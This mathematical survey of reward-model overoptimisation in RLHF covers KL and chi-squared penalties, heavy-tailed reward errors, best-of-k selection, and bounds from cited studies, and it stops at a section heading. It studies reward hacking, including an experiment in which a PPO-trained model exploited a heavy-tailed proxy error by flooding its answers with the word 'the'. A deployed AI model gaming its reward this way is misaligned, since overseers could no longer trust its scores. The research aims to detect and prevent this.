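When tilting moves the mean of a normal distribution, the coefficient equals $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 7.4 at 2 nats and 148 at 5 nats. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. For the linear reward model with a length bias of 0.5, the bound at 2 nats is 3.7 points, but the proxy overstates the true gain by only 0.45. That error grows steadily with length instead of being concentrated in one rare region.

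No method of using the scores can remove the problem entirely. Suppose a reward model scores every answer 5, which is correct except for a rare 0.01% of answers that are either all worth 10 or all worth 0. The mean squared error is 0.0025 in both cases. A method that gives the rare answers a share $q$ of the output falls short of the best policy by $5(1-q)$ in the first case and $5q$ in the second, so it loses at least 2.5 points in one of them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that any method that uses only the reference policy and the scores loses at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \text{MSE}}$ in some cases. Here $C$ is a limit on the squared coverage coefficient of the good policy that the method is meant to match.

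Best-of-$k$ selection limits the damage when $k$ is small, because it increases any answer's probability by at most a factor of $k$. The coverage coefficient is therefore at most $\sqrt{k}$. In the first example, best-of-10 returns an overrated answer 0.1% of the time, while best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

A different penalty can also help. Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is half of $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)^2]$ in their definition. The optimal weight is then

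$$w(y) = \max\{0,\ \beta\,(r(y) - \lambda)\}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Weights now grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. At $\beta = 1$, the overrated answers in the first example reach a share of 0.11% instead of 69%. Huang and colleagues prove that this penalty, with the right $\beta$, matches their lower bound up to a constant factor, and that a KL penalty can fail to do so at every $\beta$. But the right $\beta$ depends on the coverage and the reward error, which a developer may not know. The penalty also slows the move towards rare answers that really are excellent.

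A limit on the largest error would give a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average. If no score is off by more than $\delta$, each answer's probability under the learned policy is at least $e^{-2\beta\delta}$ times its probability under the policy tilted by the true reward. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, that factor is 37%. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves a similar bound that averages over answers and is unaffected by adding a constant to all rewards. But tests on a sample of answers cannot establish a limit on the largest error.

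### A neural network that must find the right feature

These examples take the reward model's errors as given. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, instead analyse how a neural network learns the reward. Its input $x$ stands for a prompt and answer together, and consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The true reward depends on a single hidden direction:

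$$r^*(x) = f(v \cdot x)$$

where $v$ is an unknown vector of length one and $f$ is a polynomial with a finite maximum. Each rating adds random noise drawn evenly from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. This noise is bounded and averages zero for every input, so the raters have no systematic bias. Any loss of true reward comes from imperfect learning and from distribution shift, the difference between the inputs in the training data and those that the optimised policy produces.

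The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer responds to the input's component along the neuron's own direction, and the second layer computes a weighted sum of these responses. The first stage of training turns the neurons' directions towards $v$. The second stage freezes these directions and fits the output weights by ridge regression.

Both stages give more weight to inputs with high rewards. In the basic version, an input with rating $y$ gets weight $e^{y/T}$. The temperature $T$ is the inverse of the optimisation pressure $\beta$, so a low temperature means strong pressure. The two stages can use different temperatures, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and the developer then tilts the reference policy by the finished reward at $T_2$.

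**Finding the direction.** The neurons start in random directions that overlap with $v$ by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Suppose the reward is $f(t) = -t^4 + 6t^2 - 3$, where $t = v \cdot x$. It peaks at $t = \pm 1.73$ and is uncorrelated with $t$, $t^2$ and $t^3$. Without weighting, the first useful signal is fourth-order, and its pull on a neuron is proportional to the cube of the overlap. Separating this weak pull from the noise takes on the order of $d^3$ ratings.

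Weighting changes the signal because it replaces $y$ with

$$y\,e^{y/T_1} = y + \frac{y^2}{T_1} + \frac{y^3}{2T_1^2} + \dots$$

The squared reward does correlate with $t^2$. The inputs with the highest rewards have a $t^2$ of about 3, while their average square along any direction perpendicular to $v$ is 1, so $v$ can be identified from these inputs. The pull is now proportional to the overlap itself, and recovery takes on the order of $d$ ratings. With 1,000 input dimensions, that is a million times fewer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

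Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons find the direction after about

$$T_1^{2(I-1)}\, d^{\max(p-1,\,1)}$$

steps, each using one new rating. Here $p$, the generative exponent, is the lowest order of signal that any transformation of the reward can reveal, and $I$ is the lowest power of the reward that reveals it. In the example both are 2, so the time is proportional to $T_1^2 d$. This gives the neurons a clear overlap with $v$. Raising the overlap to $1-\varepsilon$ takes about $T_1^2 d/\varepsilon^2$ further steps.

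The theorem requires $T_1$ to be above a threshold, because at a very low temperature a few misleading inputs with high ratings could dominate training before the network has found $v$. The threshold does not grow with the dimension $d$, unlike the temperatures required in an earlier analysis. This matters because at a high temperature the weights are nearly equal and the useful signal fades.

**Fitting the reward and deploying the policy.** Once the network has found the direction, a lower $T_2$ can bring the policy closer to the best answers, but it also makes the reward harder to learn. Let $N$ be the number of neurons and $n$ the number of ratings in the second stage. If $f$ has an ordinary rounded peak, the loss of true reward due to learning is at most proportional to

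$$T_2^{-7/4}\left(\frac{1}{N} + \varepsilon\right) + T_2^{-11/8}\, n^{-1/4}$$

times a coverage factor similar to the coefficient above. The first term comes from the network's limited ability to represent the reward, and the second from limited data. The full bound adds a cost for deploying at a temperature other than the target, and another for ignoring extremely large inputs.

Weighting by ratings favours inputs whose noise happened to be positive. With $\tau = 1$ and $T_2 = 0.5$, this raises the learned reward by 0.54 points. The shift is the same for every input, so it does not affect the policy. If raters were less consistent about some kinds of answer, the weighting would raise the learned reward more for those answers, turning random noise into a systematic bias.

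Higuchi and colleagues regard weighting by ratings as an idealised benchmark. In a version closer to practice, an existing proxy reward sets the weights. The bound becomes

$$T_2^{-1-m/2}\left(\frac{1}{N} + \varepsilon\right) + T_2^{-1-m/4}\, n^{-1/4}$$

where $m$ is the number of independent directions that the true reward and the network use together. Suppose $m = 10$ and the coverage factor stays the same. Halving $T_2$ then multiplies the data term by 11, compared with 2.6 under weighting by ratings. Because this term falls only with the fourth root of $n$, keeping it constant would take about 16,000 times as many ratings, compared with 45 times. These are worst-case figures, and a proxy with a well-behaved peak gives smaller exponents.

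The difference comes from where the weights concentrate. The true reward varies along one direction, so the inputs near its peak form a broad slab that contains many training examples even at a fairly low temperature. An imperfect proxy can vary along all $m$ directions, so the inputs near its peak may fill only a tiny ball, and that ball may be far from the inputs with the highest true reward. At a low temperature, the regression depends on the few examples in the ball. Errors elsewhere hardly count in the fit, but they affect the policy once it moves there. The learning error therefore exceeds any given tolerance at a higher temperature, which narrows the range of usable deployment temperatures. More neurons and more ratings widen it again.

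The analysis assumes normally distributed inputs, numerical ratings and exact tilting. Its formulas are upper bounds. They show how the guarantees weaken at low temperatures, but actual policies may not get worse at the same rate.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Exact tilting also hides a problem with training speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward models that rank answers correctly but give nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable parameter, called a logit, that sets its probability. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of answer $y$ is $\pi(y)(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The gradient's squared length is

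$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 (r(y)-\bar r)^2 \le \sum_y \pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)$$

If the rewards vary little under the current policy, the gradient is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward, whether true or proxy, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)^{-1/3}$, measured at the start of training. They also show that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, yet learn quickly from one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, because the second model gives a single good answer a far higher score than the rest.

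Slow training can also hide a reward model's faults. In a version of the first example with no KL penalty, where one logit controls the overrated answers and another controls the rest, gradient training takes about 90 times as long to bring the overrated answers to half the output as it would if they had started at 1%. A developer who stops early may never see the overrated answers take over, as exact tilting predicts they will.

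Razin and colleagues tested reward models on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong public reward model as the true reward and trained five proxies for it on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They built a sixth proxy by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table compares the true reward, the compressed version and two of the trained proxies, all on a common scale.

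| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. Early in training, one proxy even worked better than the true reward. Across all the rewards, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the rewards included one that was perfectly accurate but compressed. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

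Accuracy became more important as training continued. When the policy was trained on the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause this decline. A benchmark that uses other models' answers can therefore rank reward models in the wrong order for a given policy.

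### Refitting the reward to the current policy

Distribution shift can cause overoptimisation even with unlimited, unbiased ratings, if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. Suppose longer answers are better up to a point, so that an answer $t$ standard deviations longer than average is worth $t - t^2/4$. Lengths follow a normal distribution. A linear reward model learns a slope of 1 and explains 89% of the variance in true reward. Tilting moves the average length to $t = \beta$, which gives an average true reward of

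$$\beta - \frac{\beta^2 + 1}{4}$$

This rises from −0.25 to 0.75 at $\beta = 2$, then returns to −0.25 by $\beta = 4$ and keeps falling, while the proxy reward rises throughout.

When the policy's answers have an average length of $\mu$, the best slope is $1 - \mu/2$. Refitting the reward model on the policy's current answers would therefore lower the slope as the answers got longer. At the ideal average length of 2, the slope would be zero, and longer answers would no longer earn more reward.

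Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model without collecting new labels. They multiply the loss on each old comparison between answers $a$ and $b$ by an importance weight:

$$\frac{\pi(a)\,\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

The weighting makes comparisons of answers that the current policy often gives count for more. In expectation, the weighted loss equals the loss on new comparisons of answers from the current policy. The researchers alternate between training the policy and refitting the reward model. After each round, they use the latest policy as the new reference for the KL penalty.

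The main experiments used a larger reward model in place of human raters. On a summarisation task, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 63% of the time after ordinary PPO and 74% after three rounds of the new method. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the win rate was 65% with GRPO and 80% with the new method. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three percentage points.

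The main statistical drawback is that a few comparisons with large weights can dominate the fit. In the length example, 10,000 comparisons from the reference policy are as informative as about 1,350 new ones when the average length has moved by one standard deviation, and about three when it has moved by two. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight. To limit the weights, they raised them to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, but it brings back some of the bias.

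With weights this flat, the reweighting may explain only part of the improvement. In a test with one run per method, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Updating the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The full method requires retraining the reward model repeatedly, and the developer must know how likely the original policy was to give each answer in the data.

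Importance weighting cannot reveal that a region is overrated if none of the recorded comparisons includes an answer from it. New human labels on the current policy's answers would, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Other methods adapt the reward model using signals from the policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates it at each training step on the policy's latest answers, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds it the policy's internal activations with little extra computation. Such signals can keep the reward model up to date with the policy, but they do not show whether people would agree with the new scores.

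Some reward models stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with an answer key throughout training, using 25,600 answers per run from a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Over 100 steps, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. There was no sign that the policy had found answers the judge overrated. Longer training could still lead to such answers, and most tasks that rely on human preferences have no answer key to check against.

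## Independent reward error with thin and heavy tails

A reward error can defeat the KL penalty even if it has nothing to do with how good an answer is. What matters is how rare the largest errors are. Write the proxy reward as

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the answer's true reward and $X$ is the error in its score. Each answer has a fixed error, so scoring it again does not help. Assume for now that $V$ and $X$ are statistically independent across the reference policy's answers. Kwa and colleagues worked out when optimising $U$ still raises $V$.

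### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability $P(X > x)$ for large $x$. An error is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$e^{sx}\,P(X > x) \to \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal and Pareto distributions have heavy ones.

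If the error has a Pareto distribution with $P(X > x) = x^{-2}$ for $x \ge 1$, one answer in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 400 has an error above 20. With an exponential tail, $P(X > x) = e^{-x}$, the figures would be one in 22,000 and one in 485 million.

### Large proxy gains for almost no KL divergence

With the Pareto error, one answer in 100 million has an error above 10,000. Suppose a new policy gives such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The KL divergence is

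$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999 \log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}} \approx 0.0105 \text{ nats}$$

Errors above 10,000 average 20,000, so they raise the average proxy reward by about 20. The true reward does not change, because the size of the error is independent of $V$.

A higher cut-off gives the same gain with less divergence. If one in 100,000 of the policy's answers has an error above a million, the proxy again rises by 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

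The general proof follows the same steps. Raise the total probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. For large $t$, the average proxy reward rises by at least about $c$, and the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(U > t)}$$

If the proxy is heavy-tailed, then for any $a > 0$, however small, $P(U > t)$ exceeds $e^{-at}$ once $t is large enough, so the divergence is below $ac$. Because $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, some policies reach any proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

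These policies cannot gain much true reward if $V$ is light-tailed. For normally distributed $V$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy gains more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, as in the linear model. At 0.0105 nats and $\sigma = 1$, that limit is 0.14 points. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed $V$ the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Neither half of this argument uses independence. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

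The result also applies to language models, which write one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished text. A model can produce any reweighting of complete answers by adjusting its next-token probabilities.

### Why light-tailed error does less harm

Raising the average error by 10 takes at least 50 nats with a standard normal error, but only 7.6 with the exponential error. Light tails therefore make the error harder to exploit, and when the error is independent of $V$, they also preserve the optimisation of $V$.

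Exponential tilting multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta U} = e^{\beta V}e^{\beta X}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, their joint distribution splits into two factors, and tilting changes each separately. The average true reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[V e^{\beta V}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\beta V}]}$$

which is what it would be with no error at all. It rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the current variance of $V$, and approaches the highest value that $V$ can take. If $V$ has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

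The error still uses up some of the KL divergence. If $V$ and $X$ are both standard normal, gaining 2 points of true reward takes 4 nats instead of the 2 it would take without the error.

Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for light tails in general, but the limit makes sense only if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}]$ is finite at every $\beta$. A normal error meets this condition. For the exponential error, the expectation is infinite from $\beta = 1$ onward, and no best policy exists there. So with a standard normal $V$, the true gain stays below 1. For the Pareto error, the expectation is infinite at every positive $\beta$, so no best policy exists however strong the penalty.

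### Selecting answers above a cut-off

The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer draws answers from the reference policy and keeps those with a proxy reward above $t$. The table gives the average true reward of the kept answers when $V$ is standard normal.

| Cut-off $t$ | Standard normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
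| 10 | 5.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

To pass a cut-off of 100, an answer with $V = 0$ needs an error above 100, and an answer with $V = 1$ needs an error above 99. The Pareto error exceeds 99 only 2% more often than it exceeds 100, so the higher true reward hardly improves an answer's chance of passing. The exponential error exceeds 99 about 2.7 times as often as it exceeds 100. This ratio is the same for any cut-off, so raising the cut-off tilts the distribution of $V$ toward higher values only by a fixed amount. For the normal error the ratio is about $e^{99.5}$, and almost every answer that passes has a high true reward.

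Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error $X$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, the average true reward returns to its starting value as $t$ grows. They also prove that if the tail of $X$ falls faster than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

They also simulated best-of-k selection with up to 65,536 draws, giving $V$ twice the standard deviation of $X$ where possible. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which have heavy tails, it rose and then fell in all six cases, usually after 100 to 1,000 draws. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never raised the true reward significantly.

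Rescaling the scores does not help here because it leaves their order unchanged. *Whether or Where?* (2026) explains that the result of best-of-k depends on the proxy only through the average true reward at each rank. If the top-ranked answers are no better than average, rescaling cannot make best-of-k choose better ones.

### From possible policies to trained ones

The heavy-tail theorem proves that harmful policies exist, but training may not reach them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty coefficient, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case the true reward could grow too.

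They are more pessimistic about training with a cap on the divergence. Suppose the cap is 2 nats and $V$ is standard normal. A policy could use 0.01 nats on extreme Pareto errors and the rest on quality, and would then have both an inflated proxy reward and an excellent true reward. But moving another 0.012 nats from quality to errors lowers the true reward by only about 0.006 points and raises the proxy reward by another 20. Optimising the proxy therefore moves more and more of the divergence from quality to errors. For similar reasons, they expect the true reward to end up near that of the reference policy.

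To see whether ordinary training could find such a policy, they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model using PPO. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, treated as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through, the answers were still reasonable but used "the" unusually often. Later the word filled the answers, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers chose an easily exploited error and did not clip the rewards, so the test shows only that the failure can happen.

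When rewards are bounded, a policy cannot raise its average score much while its divergence stays close to zero. If all scores lie within a 10-point range, the average cannot rise by more than $10\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.7 points at 0.01 nats. A bounded proxy can still mislead training at a higher divergence, as it did with the rare overrated answers in the previous model. The bound must apply to each answer's score. If developers bound only what the average score contributes, a policy can get nearly the full reward from a few extreme errors while keeping the divergence close to zero.

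Clipping has a drawback when the true reward itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where returns are heavy-tailed and a system trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to take very large losses into account.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

The light-tailed theorem can fail if the error is not independent of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ is standard normal and the proxy scores answers exactly, except those with $V$ between −1 and 1, whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet as the cut-off rises, almost every answer above it comes from the noisy group, and the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores come mostly from answers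 near the top of the noisy range. If the noisy answers are instead those with $V$ between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, which is worse than the average of 0 without selection.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect for answers that are either correct or incorrect. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-k selection improves accuracy at first and eventually drives it to zero. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one when the number of draws $k$ roughly satisfies

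$$\log k = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this gives about 260 draws. Yano and colleagues found patterns in the scores of real reward models that are consistent with their theory.

Dependence need not be harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let $V$ and $X$ be jointly normal with mean zero, variances $a$ and $b$, and covariance $c$. For a high cut-off,

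$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > t] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,t$$

They assume that $V$ varies more than $X$, which makes the coefficient positive whatever the covariance. The true reward then keeps growing, even though the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected answers falls towards zero. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both standard normal, the correlation is 0.71 over all answers but only about 0.13 over those with a proxy above 10. A developer who measured the correlation only among the top answers might therefore reject a proxy that was useful for selecting them.

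Their heavy-tailed case is much worse. $V$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error satisfies

$$P(X > x \mid V) = e^{-V(x^2 - 1)}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

in one version. Averaged over $V$, this is again the Pareto tail $x^{-2}$, but now large errors occur mainly on bad answers. At a cut-off of 100, the average true reward is about 0.0001. Under independence, selection would have left it near 1. In this family of examples, a lighter error tail makes the true reward fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the damage.

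### Measuring the tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

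Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for inputs with very high scores. The best one they found scored 2.24 on Starling, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under the chatbot was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.3 nats from the chatbot and raise the average score by only 0.019. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could not rule out better ones.

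These models are now mainly of historical interest. More recently, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Some of its experiments used artificially created heavy-tailed rewards. These observations concern the proxy reward rather than its error, but a light-tailed proxy probably has a light-tailed error, since otherwise the extremes of $V$ and $X$ would have to cancel.

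Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four language models. The index is positive for heavy power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. The estimates were 0.9 to 1.2 when Zhou used the scores as probabilities between 0 and 1, but close to zero or slightly negative after Zhou converted them to log-odds, which have no upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

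For each prompt, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how densely answers cluster near the maximum score of a proxy bounded between 0 and 1. This differs from the heavy tail in the theorem, which a bounded score cannot have. The estimate also depends on how many top answers it uses, because using few makes it noisy and using many includes answers from outside the tail.

### A penalty on large probability ratios

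Let $w$ again be the factor by which optimisation changes an answer's probability. KL divergence is the average of $\log w$ over the optimised policy's answers. The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $w - 1$ over the same answers, which equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)^2]$. Huang and colleagues penalise half this quantity. In the first Pareto example, $w$ is 100,000 for the extreme answers, which make up 0.1% of the output. They therefore contribute 0.01 to the KL divergence and 100 to the $\chi^2$ divergence.

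Moving the cut-off further out made the KL divergence vanish, but it leaves the $\chi^2$ divergence at 100. The $\chi^2$ divergence gives complete protection only if the proxy's variance is finite, since the proxy gain is then at most the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With a tail of $x^{-2}$ the variance is infinite, and a policy that spreads its extra probability over many sizes of error can still lower the $\chi^2$ divergence, though extremely slowly. With a tail of $x^{-3}$ the variance is 0.75, and raising the average error by 10 requires a $\chi^2$ divergence of at least 133.

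Zhang and colleagues study a related family, the Rényi divergences, one of which equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. They prove that a limit on such a divergence also limits the proxy gain when the tail falls like $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. The result covers many heavy tails, but not Pareto ones, and it does not directly concern the true reward.

A guarantee for the true reward requires some link between it and the proxy. Suppose both have finite variance, and rescale them to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Let $\rho$ be their correlation. One can then write

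$$V = \rho\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,N$$

where $N$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $U$. Let $G = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[wU]$ be the proxy gain. The true gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[wV] = \rho\,G + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)N]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last average is at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Therefore

$$\text{true gain} \ge \rho\,G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

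This needs no independence and no assumption about the shape of the tails. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a similar bound by splitting the proxy instead of the true reward:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. Since $N$ is uncorrelated with $U$, the part of $w - 1$ that produces the proxy gain cannot contribute to the harm. Removing it gives

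$$\text{true gain} \ge \rho\,G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and $G = 0.8$, the three bounds guarantee gains of 0.28, 0.40 and 0.46. The third is always the strongest, but it becomes positive at the same point as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, when $G$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so the two bounds certify the same policies as improvements.

The guarantee can be very conservative. For the linear reward model with a length bias, where $\rho$ is 0.894, exponential tilting raises the true reward at any pressure, but the bounds guarantee an improvement only up to about 1.3 nats because $\chi^2$ grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but their bound is never positive. A developer who maximises the bound can always stay at the reference policy, so the true reward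 does not fall, but it may not rise either.

In their RLHF experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81, and training with the best $\chi^2$ penalty gave 16.94. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, though the $\chi^2$ runs were more consistent. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer could not do in practice.

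Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues in five environments, including RLHF. Their method did better against the worst-case reward, and its true reward remained competitive. To choose the correlation $\rho$ without using the true reward, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. For RLHF, that value was 0.4. If the actual correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee does not cover the true reward.

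## Choosing among many answers with a mistaken judge

In best-of-$k$ selection, a second language model, called the judge, can score the answers. If the judge consistently uses the wrong standard for a good answer, drawing more answers mainly makes it easier to find one that it scores too highly. Halder and Pehlevan built a solvable model of this problem that shows how many answers to draw and how strictly to follow the judge.

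### The predictor and the judge

Each question in the model is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and the correct answer is the single number $\mu_T = w_T \cdot x/\sqrt{d}$, where $w_T$ are the weights of a "teacher". The teacher also labels $n$ training examples, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each label. The predictor learns from these examples by Bayesian linear regression, with a normal prior of mean zero and variance $\gamma^2$ on each weight. The reference policy is the predictor's distribution of answers to a new question, which is normal and centred on the ridge estimate.

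The judge has different weights $w_R$, and therefore a different target, $\mu_R = w_R \cdot x/\sqrt{d}$. It gives an answer $y$ the score

$$r(y) = -(y - \mu_R)^2$$

The system draws $k$ answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)/T}$. This is the softened version of best-of-$k$ that approaches exponential tilting as $k$ grows, with $T$ again equal to $1/\beta$. As $T$ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-$k$. The error is the average squared distance between the chosen answer and $\mu_T$.

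The predictor's mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ depend on the random training inputs. This dependence disappears when $d$ and $n$ both grow large with $\alpha = d/n$ fixed below 1. The inputs' sample covariance then has the same effect as their true covariance combined with a larger ridge penalty $R$. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, $R$ solves

$$R\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1+R}\right) = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}$$

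and the predictor has

$$m = \frac{\mu_T}{1+R}, \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2 + \gamma^2\,\frac{R}{1+R}$$

With ten training examples per input dimension and $\sigma^2 = \gamma^2 = 1$, $R$ is about 0.11, so the predictions are centred 10% too close to zero and have a variance of 1.10. Noise in the training labels also adds a random error to $m$, with a variance of about 0.09 in this example. Halder and Pehlevan omit this error by assuming that the noise is small. The results below hold for any $m$ and $s^2$, so they do not depend on that assumption.

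### Unlimited answers at a fixed temperature

Let $\Delta_T = m - \mu_T$ be the predictor's bias, and let $\Delta_R = m - \mu_R$ be the distance from the judge's target to the predictor's mean. The temperature matters only relative to the spread of the answers, so define

$$t = \frac{T}{2s^2}$$

With unlimited answers, the system multiplies the predictor's normal density by $e^{-(y-\mu_R)^2/T}$. The product is another normal density. Its mean lies a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way from $m$ to $\mu_R$, and its variance is $s^2 t/(t+1)$. The error is therefore

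$$\left(\Delta_T - \frac{\Delta_R}{t+1}\right)^2 + \frac{t}{t+1}\,s^2$$

Selection reduces the spread of the answers but also pulls them towards the judge's target. Suppose the predictor is unbiased with variance 1, so its error without selection is 1, and the judge's target is off by 3. At $t = 15$, the average answer moves by 3/16, which adds 0.035 to the error, while the variance falls to 0.938. The total is 0.973, a small improvement. The error is lowest at $t = 17$, where it is 0.972. Below $t = 8$, selection increases the error.

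If the predictor is unbiased, even a very bad judge of this kind helps slightly at a high enough temperature. The reduction in variance is proportional to $1/(t+1)$, while the squared bias is proportional to $1/(t+1)^2$ and so shrinks faster as the temperature rises. If the predictor is biased and the judge's target lies on the wrong side of $m$, selection can be harmful at every temperature.

### Why a few answers can be better than many

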